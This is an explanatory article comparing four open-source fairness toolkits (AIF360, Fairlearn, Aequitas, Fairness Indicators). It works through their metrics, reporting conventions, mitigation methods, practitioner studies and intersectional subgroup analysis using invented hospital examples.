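# Open-source fairness toolkits compared: metrics, mitigation methods, and the limits of one protected attribute at a time

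## What are these toolkits, and what do their terms mean?

Fairness toolkits are free software libraries that measure whether a predictive model treats demographic groups differently. Some can also change the model or its outputs to reduce the difference. Four prominent ones are the Python libraries AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), Fairlearn, Aequitas and Fairness Indicators. They deal mainly with classifiers, which are models that sort cases, usually records in a table, into categories such as "high risk" and "not high risk".

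A hospital might use one of these toolkits to check a model that uses medical records to flag patients it predicts will become seriously ill, so that nurses can give them extra care. The hospital wants to know whether the model misses more sick patients in one group than in another. An analyst records whether the model flags each of several thousand past patients, whether the patient later became seriously ill, and which group the patient belongs to. Ideally, the patient records should predate the model, since extra care can prevent the illness. Aequitas takes these data as a table with one column for the true outcome, one for the model's score, and one or more for group membership. It then calculates error rates for each group and compares them.

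### Groups and error rates

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age by which an analyst groups people to check for unfair treatment. Fairlearn's developers call it a "sensitive feature". *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit, AIF360, points out that which attributes count depends on the application. The analyst usually picks one group as a reference and compares the others with it. In AIF360 this is the "privileged group", defined as one that has historically held a systematic advantage.

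Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* explains that deleting race from the data doesn't stop a model from using it indirectly, because other columns carry the same information. In the United States, for example, ZIP code is closely related to race, and a learning algorithm will pick up the link. Deleting the column also leaves the hospital with no way to check how the model performs for each group.

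After choosing the groups, the analyst compares the model's flags with which patients were actually sick. Each patient is either sick and flagged, sick but not flagged, well but flagged, or well and not flagged. The counts in these four categories make up the confusion matrix, and most fairness metrics are simple fractions calculated from them. The invented figures below describe 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

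| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (sick, flagged) | TP | 160 | 60 |
| False negatives (sick, missed) | FN | 40 | 40 |
| False positives (well, flagged) | FP | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives (well, not flagged) | TN | 720 | 810 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 24% | 15% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
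| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | 40% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The true positive rate (TPR), which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of sick patients the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of well patients it flags. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who are sick.

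The model misses 40 sick patients in each group, but group A had 200 sick patients and group B had only 100. A sick patient in group B is therefore twice as likely to be missed, so comparing the raw counts would mislead the hospital.

### Four definitions of fairness

Group fairness metrics compare such rates between groups. Individual fairness metrics, a separate family, measure whether a model treats similar individuals similarly. Four definitions of group fairness are very common. In their formulas, $A$ is the patient's group, $Y$ is 1 if the patient fell ill, $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the model flagged the patient, and $R$ is the predicted risk on which the flag is based.

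| Definition | Condition, for all groups $a$ and $b$ | Clinical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | The same share of each group gets extra care. |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | The model catches the same share of the sick in each group. |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | The model catches the same share of the sick, and wrongly flags the same share of the well, in each group. |
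| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$ for every risk $r$ | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 fall ill, whichever group they are in. |

The invented model fails equal opportunity by 20 percentage points and demographic parity by 9. It also fails equalized odds, which requires both error rates to match, because only the FPR does. Calibration cannot be checked from the counts alone because it concerns the risk scores, not the flags. Real data almost never show exact equality, so the toolkits report the size of the gap as a difference or a ratio, and they do not all compute it the same way.

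These definitions can pull against one another. Suppose the hospital improves the model until it catches 80% of the sick in group B as well, with the FPR still at 10%. Equalized odds now holds. Yet the model flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B, and a flag is right 67% of the time in group A and 47% of the time in group B. The cause is arithmetic. If $p$ is the share of a group that falls ill, then

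$$\text{selection rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p), \qquad \text{PPV} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}.$$

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of $p$, their selection rates must differ unless the model does no better than chance. Their PPVs must also differ unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. Achieving demographic parity in the original model by flagging more of group B would require 90 extra flags. The model missed only 40 sick patients in that group, so at least 50 of the extra flags would go to people who are well.

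That argument makes equal opportunity a reasonable default for many medical uses, but it assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Fairlearn's maintainers give the example of a company that trains a model on past job evaluations. If biased managers marked women down, the model can look accurate even though the evaluations it predicts are unfair. The hospital has the same problem if doctors miss an illness more often in group B. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all take $Y$ from the records, so none of them would reveal the missing diagnoses. Demographic parity does not use $Y$, which is one reason to check it even where nobody wants to enforce it.

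The best-known public dispute over a risk score was about this kind of choice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair. Bellamy and colleagues describe the dispute as fundamentally about which metric is right. They cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no model can satisfy all of them at once. They conclude that no metric is best in every context and that choosing one requires knowledge of the subject. The hospital therefore still has to decide which gap matters after a toolkit has calculated the numbers.

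### Three places to intervene

A mitigation method is an algorithm meant to shrink a fairness gap. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some patients' records more weight. In-processing changes the training itself, typically by adding a fairness requirement to the objective that the algorithm optimises. Post-processing changes the finished model's predictions, for example by flagging patients in group B at a lower predicted risk.

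The choice is partly practical. Post-processing needs no retraining, as Bellamy and colleagues note, so it may be the only option for a hospital that bought its model from a vendor and cannot alter it.

### Who made the four toolkits, and for whom

IBM Research released AIF360 in September 2018. Bellamy and colleagues intended it for companies that wanted to use methods from the research literature and for researchers who wanted a common place to share and compare them. The first version offered more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, covering all three stages. The AI Fairness 360 code page now lists 15 methods. Health care was among the early intended uses, and the toolkit came with loaders for three versions of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health spending. IBM handed the project to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI, in July 2020. The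 toolkit also has a version for the R language.

Fairlearn began in the same year at Microsoft Research. Miro Dudik wrote it to accompany a research paper, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, and at first it included only that paper's mitigation algorithm. According to the project history on Fairlearn's *About Us* page, Dudik, Hanna Wallach and their collaborators tried to take the method into industry and found that practitioners commonly needed to assess fairness and wanted guidance specific to their domain, but seldom needed to mitigate unfairness in a yes-or-no classifier. Assessment therefore became a central part of the library alongside mitigation. Contributors from Microsoft greatly expanded the project in late 2019, and since 2021 a community of volunteers and institutions has run it independently.

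Fairlearn's developers consider fairness in terms of harms to people and distinguish two kinds. Allocation harms occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information, and quality-of-service harms occur when it works less well for some people than for others. The hospital's model could cause both at once, since a missed patient in group B gets a less accurate prediction and loses the extra care. The developers say that no software can fully "debias" a system or guarantee fairness.

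Aequitas came from the University of Chicago, also in 2018, and began as a tool for auditing only. Its makers designed it for policymakers as well as data scientists, with a website for uploading data and a "fairness tree", a chart that helps users pick a metric. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 mitigation methods and a pipeline for running experiments from start to finish. Its team came from the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, the University of Porto and Carnegie Mellon University, and included Pedro Saleiro and Rayid Ghani from the original group. Bellamy and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the Aequitas licence ruled out commercial use, but the current package has the permissive MIT licence, which allows it.

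Jesus and colleagues also criticised AIF360 and Fairlearn for leaving users to find other packages for basic steps such as splitting the data and tuning the model. They were presenting a competing toolkit, so their criticism may be biased. However, they support their complaint about inconsistent code with an example that anyone can check, AIF360's class for the disparate impact remover method, in which most of the standard functions do nothing.

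Google announced a test version of Fairness Indicators in December 2019. Xu and Doshi (2019), in *Fairness Indicators*, presented it as a way for product teams to spot gaps in performance between groups of users. It measures these gaps but does not mitigate them; Xu and Doshi left that to separate "remediation libraries", which were then still planned. The main motive was scale, since many existing tools could not handle systems with a billion users, according to TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* guide. The tool is part of the software built around TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, though it also accepts predictions from other kinds of model with more setup. Its first case study concerned the moderation of online comments, but the confidence intervals it calculates would suit clinical work well, because they help an analyst tell a real gap from noise in a small group.

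### Releases and upkeep

The release dates below come from the toolkit comparison in Fairlearn's FAQ and are current as of June 2026.

| Toolkit | Measures | Mitigates | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Yes | Yes | 0.6.1 (April 2024) |
| Fairlearn | Yes | Yes | 0.14.0 (June 2026) |
| Aequitas | Yes | Yes, through Aequitas Flow | 1.1.0 (February 2026) |
| Fairness Indicators | Yes | No | 0.52.0 (June 2026) |

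The version number given for Fairness Indicators is that of TensorFlow Model Analysis, the library that does its calculations. That library's developers caution that updates before version 1.0 may break existing code. Fairlearn's team is now developing version 0.15. AIF360's newest release on the Python Package Index is still 0.6.1.

By June 2026, AIF360 had gone about 26 months without a release. Its earlier gaps were never much longer than 18 months, according to the dates on the *aif360* page of piwheels, a package index for Raspberry Pi computers. Piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists four Fairlearn releases over the same 26 months. Much of the work on them was maintenance, such as making the library compatible with numpy 2.0 and scikit-learn 1.6, two widely used Python data analysis packages. A snapshot of AIF360's code repository on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed 210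 open issues and no new code for over a year.

AIF360's methods are still valid, but running them can be difficult. AIF360's maintainers list Python 3.8 to 3.11 as supported, while Fairlearn now requires 3.11 or later, so 3.11 is the only version that both libraries officially support. AIF360 may well work on newer versions, but its maintainers don't promise that it will. It also needs particular versions of many other packages, and its maintainers strongly recommend a separate virtual environment, which keeps those packages away from other projects. The metrics work without extras, but several mitigation algorithms need further packages, such as TensorFlow for adversarial debiasing. These are nuisances for a one-off study, but a hospital that plans to recheck its model every few months for years would have to maintain the AIF360 installation itself, so Fairlearn or Aequitas is the safer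 choice.

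## Which fairness metrics does each toolkit compute, and why do their numbers differ?

AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas and Fairness Indicators calculate the same basic rates for each group, such as the selection rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. They differ in how they combine those rates into a single measure of unfairness. As a result, the same predictions can show no gap in AIF360, a gap of 10 percentage points in Fairlearn and a failed test in Aequitas.

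### What each toolkit can measure

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas | Fairness Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the recorded outcomes | Yes | With a workaround | With a workaround | Shows distributions |
| Confusion-matrix rates by group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual fairness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calibration by group | No | No, but scikit-learn can plot it | No | Not in the standard set |
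| Regression (predicting a quantity) | Limited | Yes | No | No |
| More than two classes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests | No | Intervals | Tests | Intervals |
| Several cut-offs in one run | No | No | Yes | Yes |

AIF360 can measure gaps in the data before anyone trains a model. Its *Fairness Metrics* page lists a class that takes a single dataset and can compare how often the recorded outcome occurs in each group. Fairlearn users can get the same figure by passing the recorded outcomes where the predictions normally go, as the tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* does with data on the COMPAS reoffending score. The same method works in Aequitas.

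Fairlearn's main tool, MetricFrame, accepts any function that takes true values and predictions, and calculates it for each group, as Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features* demonstrates. A hospital that predicts length of stay could use it to compare the average error in days between groups. The ready-made fairness functions are less flexible. For example, *Common fairness metrics* in Fairlearn's user guide notes that the demographic parity function works only for classification.

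Jesus and colleagues list regression among the things AIF360 supports, but the toolkit's main metric class accepts only outcomes with two possible values.

Aequitas and Fairness Indicators make it easier to compare cut-offs. In Aequitas, an analyst can flag the 300 patients with the highest scores, or the top 1%, 5% and 10%, and see how the gaps change. That suits a hospital with only enough nurses for a fixed number of patients. Fairness Indicators uses score thresholds instead, and TensorFlow's guide gives an example with five, from 0.1 to 0.9. A gap that is small at one cut-off may be large at another, so it is worthwhile to compare several in any toolkit, even if the analyst has to repeat the run by hand.

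Three of the toolkits help an analyst judge whether a gap might be due to chance. Fairness Indicators and Fairlearn use bootstrapping, which recalculates a metric on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Fairness Indicators uses 20 resamples, which gives only a rough interval, while Fairlearn lets users choose the number. Aequitas runs significance tests, by default at the 0.05 level.

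None of the four toolkits includes a ready-made test of calibration by group in its standard fairness metrics, which is a serious omission for clinical risk scores. The COMPAS tutorial instead uses scikit-learn to draw a calibration curve for each group.

### Why AIF360 has more than 71 metrics

Most of the metrics that Bellamy and colleagues counted are variations on a few rates. The AIF360 documentation lists the false positive rate, the difference in that rate between groups, and the ratio. It repeats the pattern for several other rates:

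- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of sick patients the model misses.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged patients who are well.
- The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged patients who are sick.
- The error rate is the share of all patients the model gets wrong.

Some entries are the same metric under another name. "Recall" means the TPR, for example, and the "equal opportunity difference" is the difference in TPR. Others carry the same information, such as the FNR, which is 1 minus the TPR, so the differences in FNR and TPR between two groups have the same size and opposite signs. A group's TPR, its FPR and the share of its members who are sick determine every other rate in its confusion matrix, so six numbers, three for each group, are enough to describe a comparison of two groups, however many metrics the toolkit prints.

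AIF360's individual fairness metrics do add something. Consistency measures whether similar patients get similar predictions:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat{y}_j\right|$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 if the model flags patient $i$, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ patients whose records most resemble that patient's. If the model flags a patient but flags only two of the five most similar patients, that patient adds 0.6 to the sum. A score of 1 means that every patient gets the same prediction as the patients most like them. The score can be misleading because similarity is based on what the records contain. If doctors record fewer symptoms for group B, the records of its sick patients will look like those of healthy patients, and a model that misses those sick patients can still score well.

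The generalized entropy index borrows its form from measures of income inequality. AIF360 gives each patient a "benefit" $b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the patient was sick. The benefit is 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a well patient whom the model flags and 0 for a sick patient whom it misses. With the default setting, the index is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

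where $\mu$ is the average benefit. It is 0 when everyone benefits equally and rises as benefits become more unequal. The scoring treats a false alarm as good luck, which is reasonable if a flag brings a nurse's visit and much less so if it brings a biopsy.

AIF360 also offers a between-group version, which compares the groups' average benefits, so false alarms and missed patients can cancel out. A group with 50 of each has an average benefit of 1, the same as a group with no errors.

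### Differences, ratios and reference groups

To compute differences, AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. For ratios, it divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's. A negative difference therefore means that the unprivileged group has the lower rate. For example, a true positive rate (TPR) difference of −0.10 means that the model detects a smaller share of sick people in the unprivileged group.

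AIF360 also requires the user to say which label is "favorable", which is easy to get wrong. Bellamy and colleagues define a favourable label as one that gives a person an advantage, such as receiving a loan. AIF360 counts a true positive when the recorded and predicted labels are both favourable. In the hospital, a flag brings extra care, so the analyst should mark "flagged" as favourable, even though the matching recorded outcome is "sick". If the analyst marks "well" as favourable, the reported "TPR" will be the share of well patients the model does not flag. For the earlier model, which caught 80% of the sick in group A and 60% in group B, with an FPR of 10% in both, this choice would change the equal opportunity difference from −0.20 to 0.

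Fairlearn has no privileged group by default. Its difference is the highest group rate minus the lowest, and its ratio is the lowest divided by the highest, so the difference is never negative and the ratio never exceeds 1. This works for any number of groups without a chosen reference group. However, the single number does not show which group is worse off, so the analyst has to look at the table of rates by group. For equalized odds, Fairlearn calculates the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate and returns the larger one, or their mean if the user asks for it.

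Aequitas divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. The default reference is the largest group, but the user can choose another or have the toolkit select the group with the lowest value of the metric. *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness* (Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson, 2018) sets the default passing range for this ratio at 0.8 to 1.25. The threshold is shown as 20% in the web version but is written as 0.8 in the configuration file. Entering 0.2 in the file would widen the passing range to between 0.2 and 5, which almost any model would meet.

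Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, swapping the reference group never changes the result when there are only two groups, but it can when there are three. For example, if three groups have FPRs of 10%, 12% and 14% and the 12% group is the reference, the other two have ratios of 0.83 and 1.17, and both pass. If the 10% group is the reference, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4, and the second fails.

Fairness Indicators also uses a reference group, called the baseline slice. It reports the percentage difference between each group and that baseline, and the user can change the baseline from a menu.

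### One model, several answers

A second invented example shows how much these conventions matter. Groups A and B each have 100 sick and 400 well patients. The model flags 80 sick and 80 well patients in group A, and 70 sick and 120 well patients in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 70% |
| FNR | 20% | 30% |
| FPR | 20% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 38% |
| PPV | 50% | 37% |

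The model misses more of the sick in group B than in group A, and it wrongly flags more of the well. The next table treats A as the privileged or reference group.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360: average odds difference | ½ × [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.70 − 0.80)] | 0 |
| AIF360: average absolute odds difference | ½ × [0.10 + 0.10] | 0.10 |
| AIF360: equalized odds difference | Larger of 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
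| Fairlearn: equalized odds difference | Larger of 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn: equalized odds ratio | Smaller of 0.70 / 0.80 and 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Aequitas: TPR ratio | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.875 (pass) |
| Aequitas: FPR ratio | 0.30 / 0.20 | 1.5 (fail) |
| Aequitas: FNR ratio | 0.30 / 0.20 | 1.5 (fail) |
| Fairness Indicators: TPR against baseline | (0.70 − 0.80) / 0.80 | −12.5% |
| Fairness Indicators: FPR against baseline | (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.20 | +50% |

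AIF360's average odds difference is 0 here because the positive FPR gap and the negative TPR gap cancel. The documentation describes a value of 0 as equality of odds, which is wrong in this case. The gaps cancel like this when a model is less accurate for one group, which is one of the main things a hospital would want to detect. When a model flags one group more often among both actual positives and actual negatives, the gaps have the same sign and the metric works as expected. This happens with COMPAS, where Black defendants had both a higher FPR and a higher TPR than white defendants at the tutorial's cut-off, each by about 20 percentage points.

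AIF360's average absolute odds difference and equalized odds difference avoid the problem because both take the absolute values of the gaps before combining them. Reading the TPR and FPR differences separately also avoids it. AIF360's newer, scikit-learn-style version of average odds difference still uses the signed average. The average predictive value difference has a similar weakness. In this example, it averages a PPV gap of −0.132 and an FOR gap of +0.038 to get −0.047.

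Fairlearn's maintainers noticed the cancellation when a contributor proposed adding an average odds metric. In the code discussion, Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one maintainer was "very surprised" that AIF360 allowed it. Another participant preferred to report the two error rates separately, because a very low FPR could offset a very high FNR in any average. They settled on the current option, which averages the absolute values of the two gaps, and kept the larger gap as the default.

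Fairlearn can also mislead, though less seriously, when it is set to compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other groups. The overall TPR here is 75% and the overall FPR is 25%, so this setting lowers the equalized odds difference from 0.10 to 0.05 for the same model. Readers therefore can't learn much from a published figure without knowing how it was calculated.

In the Aequitas results, the model passes on TPR, the share of sick patients it catches, but fails on FNR, the share it misses. Both metrics describe the same 100 sick patients in each group, and both differ by 10 percentage points between the groups. The results disagree because Aequitas compares the groups by ratio, and the same gap is a larger fraction of a small number than of a large one. If a model caught 99% of the sick patients in one group and 97% in the other, the TPR ratio would be 0.98 and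 the FNR ratio would be 3.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) compared differences and ratios mathematically and in experiments, and concluded that ratios are preferable unless the application gives a specific reason to use differences. The hospital has such a reason, because multiplying the TPR difference by the number of sick patients in group B gives the number of extra patients the model misses there, 10 in this example. Calculating that number from a ratio would also require the underlying rates.

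Aequitas' *Understanding Output* page links the passing range (0.8 to 1.25) to the "80 percent rule" for disparate impact. The Fairlearn guide explains that this rule comes from US federal employment law, where a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's can serve as initial evidence of discrimination. A court would still need proof of a causal link. Fairlearn's developers argue that the rule has no validity outside this setting and can give users a false sense of legal safety. Aequitas departs further from the rule's original use by applying the threshold to error rates as well as selection rates. A hospital should set its own limit based on the harm that a given gap would do to patients.

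The toolkits also use the same name for different metrics. Fairlearn's guide uses "statistical parity" as another term for demographic parity. In the code by Ghani and colleagues, "Statistical Parity" compares each group's share of all the flags, and "Impact Parity" compares selection rates. The two agree in the example because the groups are the same size. If group B had half as many patients and the same rates, the model would flag 95 of them against 160 in group A. The ratio of selection rates would still be 1.19, which passes, but the "Statistical Parity" ratio would be 0.59, which fails. A small minority will nearly always fail that test. Since the summary report labels a model unfair if it fails any selected criterion, users should deselect this one unless they want equal numbers flagged from each group.

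### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some fairness metrics conflict even when toolkits use identical conventions. If groups have different outcome rates, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated in every group and also have equal error rates across groups at every cut-off. The COMPAS tutorial credits the proof to Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), and a short version of the proof uses only averages.

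Let $p$ be the share of a group that falls ill. Let $T$ be the average predicted risk among the patients who fall ill, and $F$ the average among those who do not. (AIF360 computes these two averages as the "generalized" TPR and FPR.) If the model is calibrated, the average predicted risk across the whole group equals the share who fall ill:

$$pT + (1-p)F = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{F}{1-T}.$$

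If $T$ and $F$ are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so $p$ must be the same too. The only exception is $T = 1$ and $F = 0$, where the division is undefined and the model predicts every case perfectly. Apart from that exception, groups with different $p$ also cannot have matching TPRs and FPRs at every cut-off, because that would make $T$ and $F$ match.

At a single cut-off, a calibrated model can still satisfy equalized odds, but its PPVs will then differ between groups, as in the first invented example. If the TPRs and PPVs match instead, the FPRs must differ, with the same exceptions as before:

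$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the positive predictive value is 50% in both groups, and that 20% of one group and 10% of the other fall ill. The false positive rate must then be 20% in the first group and 8.9% in the second.

The COMPAS data show the conflict in practice. Court records counted 52% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as reoffending within two years. Among those rated higher risk, the rates were fairly close, at 65% and 59%. The two groups' calibration curves were also similar, though neither was close to perfect. However, 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, compared with 22% of the white defendants. Northpointe could therefore argue that the scores meant roughly the same thing for both groups, even though, as ProPublica pointed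 out, false alarms fell mostly on Black defendants.

The tutorial adds that ordinary training usually produces calibrated scores, but equal error rates usually require deliberate intervention. A hospital that doesn't intervene will therefore tend to get something closer to Northpointe's kind of fairness (calibration) than to ProPublica's (equal error rates).

The conflict does not apply to the hypothetical model with an FPR of 20% in group A and 30% in group B, because 20% of the patients in each group are sick. It is mathematically possible for the hospital to close both gaps and keep the scores calibrated, though it may need better data on group B.

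### How a user is meant to choose

The best-known aid to choosing a metric is the fairness tree that comes with Aequitas. The user first decides whether to focus on who gets selected or on who bears the errors. For selection, the user then chooses between equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to each group's size. For errors, the choice of metric depends mainly on whether the action that follows a flag is punitive or assistive.

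If an action is punitive, such as detention, errors harm the people who are wrongly flagged, so the tree leads to metrics based on false positives. The FPR is for users concerned about everyone who should have been left alone, and the FDR is for users concerned about the people who were flagged. If an action is assistive, such as extra nursing, errors harm the people who are missed, so the tree leads to metrics based on false negatives. The FNR covers everyone who needed help, and the FOR covers the people who did not receive it.

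The hospital's flag is assistive, so the FNR is the natural choice, and the model in the last example fails with a ratio of 1.5. An analyst who framed the same goal as "equal opportunity" and chose the TPR would see the model pass. The tree therefore helps identify which patients matter most, but analysts still need to look at the rates themselves. Many clinical actions are also hard to classify. An alert that leads to a scan with radiation helps a sick patient but does some harm to a healthy one, so the hospital would need to watch both error rates.

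Fairlearn's guide gives similar advice in words. It suggests equal opportunity when missing a true case is much worse than raising a false alarm, and equalized odds when the two errors matter about equally. It also warns that people often misapply demographic parity.

The guide includes a caution about combining data from different settings. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women. A department-by-department analysis found bias against women in only four of 85 departments and against men in six. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. A similar gap could appear in a hospital's combined data if one group's patients are concentrated in a ward where the model flags few people. MetricFrame's "control features" let the analyst compare groups within each ward. These comparisons show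 where a gap arises, but the analyst must still judge whether the gap is fair, since the way patients reach different wards may itself be unfair.

### What happened when practitioners tried the toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 people from industry use Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work, and they averaged three years of machine learning experience. The participants received records of about 650 Portuguese secondary school students and built a model to decide who needed extra tutoring. They then explored the two toolkits for about half an hour, chose one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

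Most of them copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would imply. Nine assumed sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other columns might carry the same information.

The toolkits also influenced what the participants tried to predict. Seven first planned to treat the task as regression, a natural way to predict grades, but five of them switched to classification after seeing that both toolkits supported it better. One said the switch made it easier to use Fairlearn's example notebook. A similar choice in a hospital could replace a useful estimate of risk with a cruder yes-or-no flag just to suit the software.

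The study was small, the participants were new to the tools, and an hour-long session encourages shortcuts. Still, participants said they would work in much the same way in their jobs because time is always short. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

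Deng and colleagues chose Fairlearn and AIF360 because Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, had identified them as among the most useful and best documented. Lee and Singh compared six toolkits with what practitioners needed and found gaps, including poor integration with practitioners' existing workflows. Ten of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants also said that a toolkit had to fit easily into their workflow, and eight noticed that Fairlearn's code resembles scikit-learn, which they already used.

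Participants also wanted help explaining results to colleagues who don't write code, and guidance from people who knew the subject. One planned to consult education and legal experts before building a model. In a hospital, clinicians could decide whether a missed patient or a false alarm does more harm before an analyst opens the toolkit. If nobody decides, the studies suggest that analysts will often use whatever metric is in the example code. An analyst who copies AIF360's average odds difference could then report a gap of zero for a model that has higher rates of both missed patients and false alarms in group B.

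## Can the toolkits measure fairness across several protected attributes at once?

Fairlearn, AIF360 and Fairness Indicators can compare intersectional subgroups, which are people who share a combination of protected attributes, such as Black women, though the analyst usually has to request this comparison. Aequitas checks each attribute separately unless the analyst combines the attribute columns first. Interpreting the results is harder than getting them, because subgroups are often small and small groups show large gaps by chance.

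### How a gap can disappear

Suppose the hospital's data include 400 sick patients, 100 for each combination of race and sex. The table shows the TPR for each group.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| White | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model misses half of the sick Black women and White men but only a tenth of the sick Black men and White women. Single-attribute analysis, which compares groups by one protected attribute at a time, would not reveal this gap of 40 percentage points. It would show no difference between Black and White patients or between women and men, so the model would get a perfect score on equal opportunity.

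The idea of considering protected attributes together comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined "intersectionality" in 1989 (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022, *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*). Crenshaw showed that Black women experience discrimination beyond what they face for being Black or for being women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to classifiers in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a classifier gives a positive label to every Black man and every White woman and to nobody else, so half of each race and half of each sex gets the label. They called this "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not anyone intends it, and found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data.

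Perfect cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation is common because a group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. For Black patients,

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{Black}} = w \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{Black women}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{Black men}},$$

where $w$ is the share of sick Black patients who are women. An average lies between the numbers that go into it. The best-served subgroup therefore does at least as well as the best-served race, and the worst-served subgroup does at least as badly as the worst-served race. It follows that the widest gap between subgroups can never be smaller than the gap by race alone or by sex alone.

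The same argument works for selection rates, FPRs and PPVs, with different weights. It doesn't work for AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, because a group's AUROC also depends on how the model ranks patients from different subgroups against each other. It can also fail if the analyst leaves small subgroups out of the comparison.

Broad categories hide gaps in the same way. Wang and colleagues note that AIF360 codes race as White and non-White, so a single rate for all non-White patients averages over groups that may have little in common.

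### What each toolkit allows

In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) introduced a Python toolkit for checking clinical models across several attributes. They argued that the widely used libraries, including the four discussed here, are largely designed around one attribute and "do not natively support" more complex assessments. The libraries' documentation supports this claim for Aequitas but not for the other three.

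| | What is possible | What happens by default | What the documentation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Any metric for every subgroup | Uses whichever columns the analyst supplies | Examples with one column and with several |
| AIF360 | Any metric for every subgroup, plus a search for badly served ones | Compares one privileged group with one unprivileged group | Subgroup examples based on sex and age |
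| Aequitas | Subgroups, if the analyst merges the columns | Checks each attribute separately | Separate results for each attribute |
| Fairness Indicators | Metrics for any combination the analyst lists | Uses the listed slices | A one-attribute template, and a guide that also shows how to combine two |

Fairlearn makes this easiest. According to Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, an analyst who gives MetricFrame several sensitive features gets the chosen metrics for every combination of their values. With race and sex as the sensitive features, MetricFrame would report all four rates in the table above and a widest gap of 0.4. The analyst could instead enter race as a control feature and sex as the sensitive feature. MetricFrame would then report the gap between women and men within each race, but it would not compare Black women with White women.

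AIF360's main metric class compares two groups, and the analyst can define each by a combination of attributes, as an example in AIF360's early documentation does with sex and age. However, the analyst has to know in advance which subgroups to compare. If the analyst lists Black women and Black men together as the unprivileged group, the class pools them, and the comparison is by race alone.

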